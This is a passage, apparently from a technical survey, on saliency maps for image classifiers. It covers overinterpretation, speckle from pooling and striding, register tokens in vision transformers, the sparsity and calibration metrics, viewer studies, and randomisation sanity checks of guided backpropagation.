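The head is the last part left, so the algorithm restores it first. With only the head visible, the confidence is 0.80, above the threshold, so the head is a sufficient subset. The algorithm then sets the head aside, searches the rest of the photo, and finds that the legs are also sufficient, with a confidence of 0.75. The grass and fence together reach only 0.15, so the search ends.

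Listing both subsets shows viewers that either the head or the legs would have been enough, which avoids the problem that redundant evidence creates for a single minimal map.

The algorithm guarantees that removing any single feature from a subset would bring the confidence below the threshold, but not that the subset is the smallest possible, because a different order of masking might have led to a smaller one. It is also slow, since ranking the roughly 50,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 photo one at a time would mean running the classifier more than a billion times.

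### Minimal maps that people cannot read

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to standard image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. To make the search fast enough for ImageNet, they used the gradient to rank pixels and masked them in batches.

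On CIFAR-10, a classifier could reach 99 per cent confidence from an average of less than 5 per cent of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50 pixels, which were often scattered. Carter and colleagues then kept the top-ranked 5 per cent of pixels in every test image, masked the rest and measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on whole images.

| Classifier | Whole images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
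|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of these images with the same 5 per cent of pixels visible. They got 19.2 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and roughly 94 per cent for people who see whole images. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour helped a little, since blue suggests a plane, a ship or a bird. The participants' accuracy rose as more pixels became visible.

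On ImageNet, a classifier needed 9 per cent of the pixels on average to reach 90 per cent confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders of the photos, away from the main object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. For traffic lights and street signs, they included patches of sky.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. To test whether the patterns were real properties of the data, they trained new classifiers on the selected pixels alone. On CIFAR-10 these were 92.5 to 95.0 per cent accurate, while classifiers trained and tested on random pixels reached only about 50 per cent. On ImageNet, training on 10 per cent of the pixels gave 71.4 per cent accuracy, about six points below the original classifier.

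In the retraining experiment, the new classifier may have inferred the original classifier's answer from the arrangement of the visible pixels, whatever the image showed, because the selection kept the pixels that supported that answer in both the training and test images. Showing that a few pixels are sufficient for a classification also doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on them. A classifier that recognises a bird from 50 pixels on a blank background may use other evidence when it sees the whole picture.

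Even an accurate minimal set can create a visual artefact. When Carter and colleagues combined the selected pixels from all the test images into a heat map for ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. A viewer could easily have concluded that the bottom edge of the image was especially informative.

If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a faithful map has to look nonsensical. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards what people expect could persuade people that the model works as intended. But they found the scattered pixels in their study by masking, not from gradients, so their results don't prove that the speckle in a gradient map marks pixels the classifier relies on.

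### Speckle from pooling and striding

Some of the speckle comes from the way convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block, for example 2 by 2 cells. When the gradient travels back through the network, it goes only to the cell that held the largest number, and the other three get zero. Average-pooling shares the gradient equally among the four cells.

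In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the speckle to max-pooling. They measured how much of a map consists of high frequencies, or rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Gradient-based maps contained more high frequencies than maps from masking methods, and in ResNet50 the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the amount differed clearly from that in the original network.

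Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it moves across the image, has a similar effect. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example with an image of 16 by 16 identical pixels and the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. In every block of four pixels, three get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1, so the gradient map shows a regular pattern even though the image is uniform. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that some filters in ResNet50 cover a single cell and move two at a time, so only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through them.

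Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the saliency method uses it. They choose the cut-off for each combination of network and method by trying different values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. This score is the result of an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance, minus that of the deletion test. On other images with ResNet50, the filter raised the score of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE reached 0.41 but took 626 seconds to produce 100 maps, while the filtered gradient took less than a second.

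The improvement is less conclusive than it looks, because Muzellec and colleagues used the same score to choose the cut-off. The filter made almost no difference on another test, which compares importance scores with the effect of masking random groups of pixels. They attribute this to a bias in that test towards high frequencies. They also found that a filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient, which is more direct evidence that the removed part carried little information.

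*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) accepts that pooling is the likely reason gradient methods do badly on convolutional networks, and includes FORGrad in its comparison. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that FORGrad's filter uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies, which also make up edges and fine details. Its own method therefore varies high and low frequencies separately.

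### Does smoothing remove real signal?

The gradient in Herdt and colleagues' example describes the network correctly, because brightening the fourth pixel in a block would lower the output. But the pattern depends on where the grid falls, so moving the photo by one pixel would put the −1 on a different part of the scene. The untrained network's speckle is also a real property of that network, but it can't show which evidence the network learned to use, because the network had not learned anything.

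In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against treating speckle as noise. They argue that it reflects sharp changes in the function the network computes. They trained networks that differed only in how much the sharp corner of the ReLU was rounded off. The sharper the corner, the more high frequencies the gradient maps contained on average. This held for three sets of images, one of them at two sizes, with ten training runs for each. On their account, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce clean maps by explaining a smoother substitute for the network, and the viewer isn't told how much the substitute differs from the network.

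A gradient can also exaggerate sharp changes, however. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over altered inputs dampens them. A function of one variable shows how large the effect can be:

$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 1000x, \qquad f'(x) = \cos x + 10\cos 1000x$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but it dominates the derivative. Averaging the derivative over normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the ripple almost disappears and the main wave hardly changes. The raw derivative correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in $x$, but the averaged derivative better predicts the effect of changes large enough to matter.

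Most viewers want to know which parts of a photo contributed to the answer, so averaging gradients should usually serve them better than using the raw gradient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) likewise suggests that meaningful directions may be clearer in local averages than in the gradient at one point. Someone checking whether an invisible change could alter the answer needs the raw gradient, because averaging smooths out the small fluctuations they are looking for.

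The remedies also risk losing different kinds of signal. SmoothGrad averages over pixel values without blending neighbouring pixels, so a single pixel with a large and steady effect can stay bright. FORGrad would spread that brightness over the surrounding pixels, and XRAI would average it into a region. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, as Carter and colleagues suspected some do, both methods could replace accurate dots with a plausible but inaccurate patch.

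Herdt and colleagues found signs of such a loss. They replaced the striding steps in several networks with smoother ones and trained the new networks to match the originals. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent, and the maps had less checkerboard noise. For DeepLift maps from inside the ImageNet networks, the insertion score improved by 2.14 per cent but the deletion score got 11.8 per cent worse. They suggest that striding makes some pixels count more than others in the original network, while the smoother version relies on pixels more evenly.

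Another option is to smooth the model instead of the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues got cleaner plain gradients from networks with rounded ReLU units, and Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps after adding noise to the training images. These maps describe the model people will use, provided they are willing to use the retrained one.

### Hot spots in vision transformers

FORGrad helped less with vision transformers, and Muzellec and colleagues suspected a different cause there. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map over the image.

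In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in these maps, often in plain areas of background. The spots came from tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as usual. These tokens made up about 2 per cent of the total in DINOv2, a widely used model. They appeared only in the larger versions of the model, after about a third of training, and on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

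To find out what these outlier tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a token's position with 22.8 per cent accuracy from outliers and 41.7 per cent from ordinary tokens. They were much better at identifying what the whole image showed when given an outlier. On photos of aircraft, they identified the type with 79.1 per cent accuracy from a single outlier token, compared with 17.1 per cent from an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

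So a bright spot on the sky may correctly show that the token matters and still mislead viewers. They infer that the patch of sky under the spot influenced the answer, when the token no longer holds much information about that patch. Spatial smoothing would not correct this. It would spread the spot into a blob, which might look even more like an object.

Darcet and colleagues instead gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any part of the image. After training with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens and the attention maps became smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and the score of a program that uses DINOv2's internal features to find objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photos. The same program did slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP,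 so cleaner maps did not always make objects easier to find.

Registers are now standard in some designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default and credits its clearer attention maps to them combined with a different way of encoding position. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to an already trained model without retraining it, and finds that using more than one makes a negligible difference. It suggests that their main role may be to hold the unusually large values. This would weaken the idea that the model needs several places to store information, but there would still be a reason to keep those values off the image patches.

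## Measuring sparsity and brightness calibration on bird images

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye whether maps were clean, and Muzellec and colleagues chose their filter by a faithfulness score, so neither measured how concentrated a map looks. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) proposed a measure of this called sparsity. They also proposed two measures of calibration, which is whether an area's brightness is proportional to its effect on the classifier's output, and tried all three measures on photographs of birds. Boggust and colleagues later adopted sparsity as a test of minimality and called calibration the most direct test of perceptual correspondence.

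### The deletion and insertion tests

Gomez and colleagues started from the two tests Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. In their version of the deletion test, a program blacks out the part of the photo under each cell of the map in turn, from most to least important, until the whole photo is black. It then divides all the class scores by the highest one, plots them against the share of the photo that is black, and measures the area under the curve.

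A small area is better because it means the class score fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the photo and sharpens it part by part, again from most to least important, so a large area is better.

In an invented example, a photo has four equally large parts, which contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the class score, and the contributions add up. If the map ranks the parts correctly, removing them in ranked order lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375. With the reverse ranking, the scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the area is 0.625.

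The deletion and insertion tests use the importance scores only to rank the parts of an image, so maps that look very different can get the same result. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a map of a bird photo. They multiplied its scores by a coefficient and applied a softmax function, which exaggerates the gap between high and low scores. The larger the coefficient, the more the map narrowed to a small bright area. All four versions they show have identical results on both tests.

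This is reasonable if the only question is which parts matter most, but a viewer also sees how much brighter one part is than another, and would draw different conclusions from a broad glow and a small spot. The two tests remain common, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a saliency method on them directly, using a smooth approximation of the sorting step. We can't expect training on the ranking alone to make brightness proportional to importance.

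### Sparsity

Sparsity is a map's highest score divided by its average score. Because saliency methods produce scores in different ranges, Gomez and colleagues first normalise the map:

$$S' = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = \frac{S'_{\max}}{S'_{\text{mean}}} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}$$

After normalisation the highest score is 1, so sparsity depends only on the average brightness of the map. High sparsity means that most of the map is dark.

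Suppose a saliency method gets the four contributions in the example exactly right. The table compares the normalised map with a version in which each normalised score is cubed.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Sparsity | Correlation with importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Normalised map | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
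| Cubed map | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.91 |

Cubing keeps the ranking, so the deletion result is still 0.375. Sparsity rises from 2.0 to 3.0, which counts as an improvement. But the map has become less accurate, because part 2 contributes three-quarters as much as part 1 and now has less than a third of its brightness.

Sparsity also depends heavily on the single highest score. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, 20 with a score of 0.5 and the rest with 0. The average is 0.1, so sparsity is 5. If an error gives one of the empty pixels a score of 5.0, the average rises to only 0.15 and sparsity jumps to about 33. The map's minimality result improves greatly, even though the 20 original pixels drop to a tenth of full brightness, where a viewer could easily miss them.

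If the faulty pixel instead scores −5.0, normalisation raises every other pixel to at least 0.91, and sparsity falls to about 1.1.

The number of cells also matters because sparsity can't exceed it. The limit is 196 for a 14 by 14 map and 49 for a 7 by 7 map, so comparing coarse maps with fine ones can be misleading.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity ignores the classifier's output, and they meant it to be used alongside tests that take the output into account. On its own, sparsity can't show whether the features a map marks were necessary, as the definition of minimality requires. For example, a map with one bright pixel in a random place would get the highest possible sparsity.

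### Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation

Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if, for any two elements $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{s_i}{s_j} = \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

where $s$ is an element's score and $v$ is its effect on the class score. An element with twice the effect should be twice as bright. Sundararajan and colleagues had asked for much the same with their "graphical integrity".

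To measure calibration, Gomez and colleagues reuse the masking procedure of the deletion test. If $c_0$ is the class score for the untouched photo and $c_k$ the score after $k$ parts have gone black, the effect of step $k$ is

$$v_k = c_{k-1} - c_k$$

Deletion Correlation is the ordinary linear correlation between these effects and the importance scores of the parts masked at each step:

$$\text{DC} = \frac{\sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})(v_k - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_k (v_k - \bar{v})^2}}$$

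Insertion Correlation follows the insertion test instead. The program sharpens the parts one by one, takes the rise in the class score at each step, $v_k = c_k - c_{k-1}$, and correlates it with the importance scores in the same way. Both measures range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that brightness tells a viewer almost nothing about the size of the effect. (The numbering in the original formulas, taken literally, pairs each part with the effect of the next one. This is probably a slip.)

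In the four-part example, masking a part causes a drop equal to its contribution, so the correlations in the table are the Deletion Correlations of the two maps. The normalised map scores 1.00 but is not perfectly calibrated. Part 1 contributes 1.33 times as much as part 2 but is 1.5 times as bright after normalisation, and part 4 is dark although it contributed 0.1.

Normalisation thus breaks the paper's own definition of perfect calibration, but it doesn't change Deletion Correlation, because a correlation stays the same when you subtract a constant from all the scores or multiply them all by the same positive number. Dividing by the highest score without subtracting the lowest would keep the ratios, giving 1, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and Deletion Correlation would also be 1.00.

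Deletion Correlation also stays the same if software later clips the scores or applies an uneven colour scale, although the viewer then sees different proportions.

Gomez and colleagues believed they were the first to propose an objective measure of calibration for saliency maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a measure from 2020 that also correlates importance with the fall in the class score. That measure was meant to test faithfulness, which is closer to what Deletion Correlation does.

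### Results on the bird photographs

Gomez and colleagues used CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They compared RISE, Grad-CAM and several relatives of Grad-CAM on the ResNet50 classifier. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM's formula for weighting the feature maps, while Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set the weights from the classifier's output without using gradients. A sixth method, labelled only AM, is probably the plain activation map.

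| Method | Sparsity | Deletion Correlation | Insertion Correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 8.54 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.0215 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.0161 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 6.63 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
| Score-CAM | 5.96 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.0207 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.0286 | 0.16 |
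| AM | 4.04 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.0362 | 0.22 |

Grad-CAM++ did best on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion, RISE on Deletion Correlation and Ablation-CAM on sparsity, so a researcher could argue for any of the four by choosing which metric to report. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

Grad-CAM's sparsity of 5.28 corresponds to an average brightness of roughly 0.19 after normalisation, and Ablation-CAM's 8.54 corresponds to roughly 0.12. Ablation-CAM's maps are darker overall, with more of the brightness in a small area.

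RISE is clearly ahead on Deletion Correlation, at 0.57 compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for the others. Part of its lead may be because RISE, like the test, works by masking. But in a single map with a correlation of 0.57, a linear fit to the importance scores would explain only about a third of the variation in the effects of masking. At 0.35, it would explain about an eighth.

Insertion Correlation was near zero for every method. Gomez and colleagues say the saliency scores reflected the effect on the output no better than random values would. They add that this doesn't make the methods unsatisfactory, because none was designed for calibration.

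They also tested five classifiers that produce their own attention maps. Sparsity ranged from 2.18 for ProtoPNet to 16.02 for BR-NPA, and Insertion Correlation was again close to zero. BR-NPA, which Gomez and Mouchère had developed with others, came first on deletion, insertion and sparsity. These results are harder to compare with the rest because each design is a different classifier, and Gomez and colleagues used only the first of the several maps each produces.

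### The effect of a part depends on what is already hidden

RISE had the highest Deletion Correlation in the table but one of the lowest Insertion Correlations. The two results differ because they depend on the order and manner of masking as well as on the maps themselves.

The sheep photo used earlier to explain sufficient input subsets shows why the order of masking matters. The classifier's confidence in "cow" was 0.95 for the whole photo, 0.80 without the black sheep's head, 0.85 without its legs and 0.15 without either. Confidence falls sharply only when both parts are hidden, so whichever part the program masks second appears to have the larger effect. The head appears to have an effect of 0.15 if it is masked first and 0.70 if it is masked second, while the legs appear to have an effect of 0.10 if masked first and 0.65 if masked second.

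Averaging over both orders gives an effect of 0.425 for the head and 0.375 for the legs. It is therefore sensible for a map to show the two as almost equally bright, but Deletion Correlation would compare the map with 0.15 and 0.65. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, extend this averaging to every combination of the other features. Calculating them exactly requires $2^d$ combinations for $d$ features, which is impossible for an image map of ordinary size.

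Insertion can also misjudge the importance of parts that a classifier needs to see together. For example, a classifier may need both the beak and the wing to tell two species apart. Sharpening whichever part comes first would then hardly change the class score, and sharpening the second would change it a lot, even if the two were equally important. This might contribute to the low Insertion Correlations on the bird photos, though Gomez and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

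### Masked photos are unlike the training photos

The classifier was trained on ordinary photographs of birds. When black squares cover parts of an image, its score may drop because the image differs from those photographs, not because an important part is missing. All four masking tests have this weakness.

Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of it in ResNet50's internal representations of 100 photos at various stages of the deletion and insertion tests. They plotted these representations in two dimensions using UMAP, a standard technique, together with those of 500 unaltered photos. When only 40 per cent of a photo was masked, its representation was already far from those of the unaltered photos. Blurring also moved the representations away, but less far, probably because it keeps the coarse structure of the image. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so this one shows that the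 network represents the altered images differently, but not how far off its scores are.

Researchers still don't agree on how to hide part of an image. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) repeats the warning that black patches are unnatural and that blurring also makes images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Some researchers instead use a test called ROAD, which *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) describes as avoiding this mismatch without retraining the classifier. Another approach is to include masked images in the training data. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) found that this made rankings of saliency methods more consistent from image to image but required more computation. The rankings then apply to a classifier trained on masked images.

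This choice can change which method ranks highest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had already found that researchers calculated such tests inconsistently, which significantly affected the results, and that rankings based on them could be untrustworthy. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022) found that tests that hide the important areas of embryo images tended to favour attention models, while tests that keep only those areas favoured methods applied after training.

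### Entropy and the Gini index

Two other common measures of a map's complexity use all the scores and not just the highest and the average. Entropy treats the map as a probability distribution. With each pixel's share of the total written as $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 for a map with all its importance in one pixel and highest for a perfectly even map. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, treats low entropy as a sign of a good heat map.

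The other measure is the Gini index. *Smaller is Better* (2025) sorts the $d$ scores from lowest to highest and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{s_{(k)}}{\sum_j s_j} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score. An even map gets 0, and a map with a single bright pixel gets close to 1.

The 100-pixel map with the faulty bright pixel shows how the measures differ:

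| Measure | Before the error | After the error | Change that counts as cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 5 | 33 | Higher |
| Gini index | 0.80 | 0.85 | Higher |
| Entropy (bits) | 4.32 | 3.80 | Lower |

The error improves all three results, but the Gini index and entropy change far less than sparsity, so they are safer to use when a map may contain stray bright pixels.

None of the three measures depends on where the pixels are. Twenty bright pixels scattered across the sky get the same results as twenty joined in one patch on a bird's head, although the two maps look very different. The measures also rest on the assumption that less is better. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which concerns satellite and aerial images, gives the example of an image labelled "forest" in which trees cover nearly everything. The Gini index gave a better score to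 a map that marked one small area than to one that marked the trees evenly, although the even map may well have better explained why the classifier answered "forest".

### Do viewers prefer sparser maps?

Gomez and colleagues did not test any of their measures on people. They suggested that a map with a precise focus might be easier to understand, but wrote that a user experiment would have to establish how far sparsity and calibration help. In the experiment they outlined, participants would see maps from different methods and try to predict the classifier's answers. The researchers would then check which measures ranked the methods in the same order as the participants' accuracy did. They worried that the differences between methods might be too small to detect.

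Later papers have treated the suggestion as fact. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, states that high sparsity makes a map clearer and easier to understand. *Smaller is Better* also links sparser scores with more comprehensible explanations.

The largest comparison with viewers' ratings doesn't support this. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained 24 people to rate explanations of image classifiers on a five-point scale, with five people rating each explanation. The researchers correlated the ratings of the saliency maps with the Gini index. The correlation was −0.08 for whether an explanation was easy to understand and −0.14 for whether it matched how the person would have explained the answer. Sparser maps got slightly lower ratings, but sparsity would account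 for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

The second question may have favoured larger maps, because people asked to explain why a photo shows a dog might point to the whole dog. When Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict these ratings, it also favoured large highlighted areas. Scores from faithfulness tests predicted ease of understanding no better than the Gini index did. Their linear correlation with it was between 0.03 and 0.08, depending on how the researchers altered the images. The raters were all aged 19 to 37 and lived in India. The study measured what they thought of the maps, not whether they understood the classifiers.

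In a free-text comparison from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants called the maps of an ordinarily trained classifier too noisy, and often found those of a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks sharper but incomplete. Adding a smoothing step to the second classifier produced the maps that 58 per cent of participants considered most comprehensible. A measure that always gives more concentrated maps a higher score can't be used to find this balance between too much and too little marking.

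*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested sparsity in bar charts of Shapley values rather than in images. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews using Shapley values calculated in eight different ways. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, and none of the standard measures predicted which explanations participants would find clear. The sparsest version was among those they tended to rate as confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results for images may differ. Clutter is a much bigger problem in a heat map of thousands of pixels than in a chart of a few named features.

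Sparsity is supposed to make a saliency map easier for people to understand, so the arguments against this kind of check don't apply to it. *Less is More* (2025) argues for judging saliency maps by objective tests of faithfulness rather than by people's opinions, since a map's purpose is to identify what influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argued for keeping people out of judgements of faithfulness.

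The experiment that Gomez and colleagues outlined would also need to ask participants what they think the model used. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people predict a model's decisions about time series (measurements taken over time) from explanations of varying correctness. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the model had used. Judged by prediction accuracy alone, they would have seemed to understand the explanation.

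## Guided backpropagation maps that stay sharp when the model is randomised

Guided backpropagation is a saliency method that produces sharp maps in which people can easily recognise the object in a photo. In 2018, two groups of researchers found that its maps could look just as recognisable when the network had random weights. Such a network has learned no evidence for any class, so whatever people recognise in its map can't come from such evidence.

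### Dropping the negative gradients

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation to see what the higher layers of an image classifier had learned. Like the plain gradient, it starts from an output and works back through the network to the pixels. The two methods differ in how they treat ReLU units. The plain gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was active for this photo, meaning that its input was positive, and stops there if it wasn't. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the gradient arriving from the layer above must be positive:

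$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbb{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

Here $a$ is the unit's input, $R_{\text{above}}$ is the gradient arriving from above and $R_{\text{below}}$ is what the method passes on. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The deconvnet, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, uses only the second condition.

In an invented example, one pixel feeds three ReLU units, each with a weight of 1, and the output is the score for "cow".

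| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Pixel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active for this photo | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Gradient from above | 2 | −3 | 4 | |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The plain gradient correctly shows that brightening the pixel slightly would lower the "cow" score. Guided backpropagation gives the pixel a positive value because it ignores unit B, whose activity lowers the "cow" score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method computes an "imputed" gradient, not a true one.

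The maps look crisp partly because guided backpropagation removes much of the cancellation between positive and negative contributions at each pixel. In a plain gradient map, the larger of the two can change from one pixel to the next, which looks like speckle. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out, guided backpropagation displays only pixels that provide positive evidence all the way up the network, so many more pixels get a score of exactly zero. Springenberg and colleagues presented the sharper pictures as the method's advantage, which they established by comparing pictures.

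### Replacing what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can help people debug a model only if a different model would have produced a different map. The first of their two tests replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The cascading version starts at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and works down until the whole network is random, making a new map of the same photo after each step. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained.

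In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps for CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't have explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

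For the weight test, they randomised Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One used the signed scores and the other used only their magnitudes. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps window by window, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four gave values close to zero when they compared gradient maps of 50 photos with random noise.

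| Method | After randomising the weights | After randomising the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changed visibly but still marked plausible parts of the image |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

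Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, also hardly changed when the weights were random. In the most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a dataset used to predict children's ages from their bones, once with a trained network and once with completely random weights. They called the two maps "virtually indistinguishable".

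The label test gave a less extreme result. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network was trained on random labels, though the overall map looked different.

Adebayo and colleagues' verdicts did not always match the similarity measures. On SSIM, Grad-CAM maps from Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did, yet Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. The evidence against guided backpropagation is stronger because its maps both looked similar to the originals and scored as similar.

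### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image without any training or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photos with maps from several saliency methods and found a striking resemblance. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to the edge detector's output and also changed least in the randomisation tests.

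A very small network shows how outlines can get into a map. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient of the output $l$ at pixel $x_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $w_{km}$ are the filter's nine weights and $a$ is 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for the others. In an evenly lit area, the nine ReLUs around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some of them switch, and the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears even if the weights are random.

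Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. But the plain gradient also produces outlines in the small network, and it passed their tests, so guided backpropagation must have some further property that keeps its maps intact.

### How a random network redraws the photo

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that these maps stay sharp when the model is randomised because guided backpropagation drops negative gradients. They start with a network that has a layer of small random filters followed by a layer of class scores. Each filter $w$ covers a small patch $y$ of the image, and its ReLU is active only when $w \cdot y$ is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

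For any patch, about half of the random filters are active. These filters all lean towards the patch but otherwise point in every direction, so adding up enough of them cancels everything except the direction of the patch:

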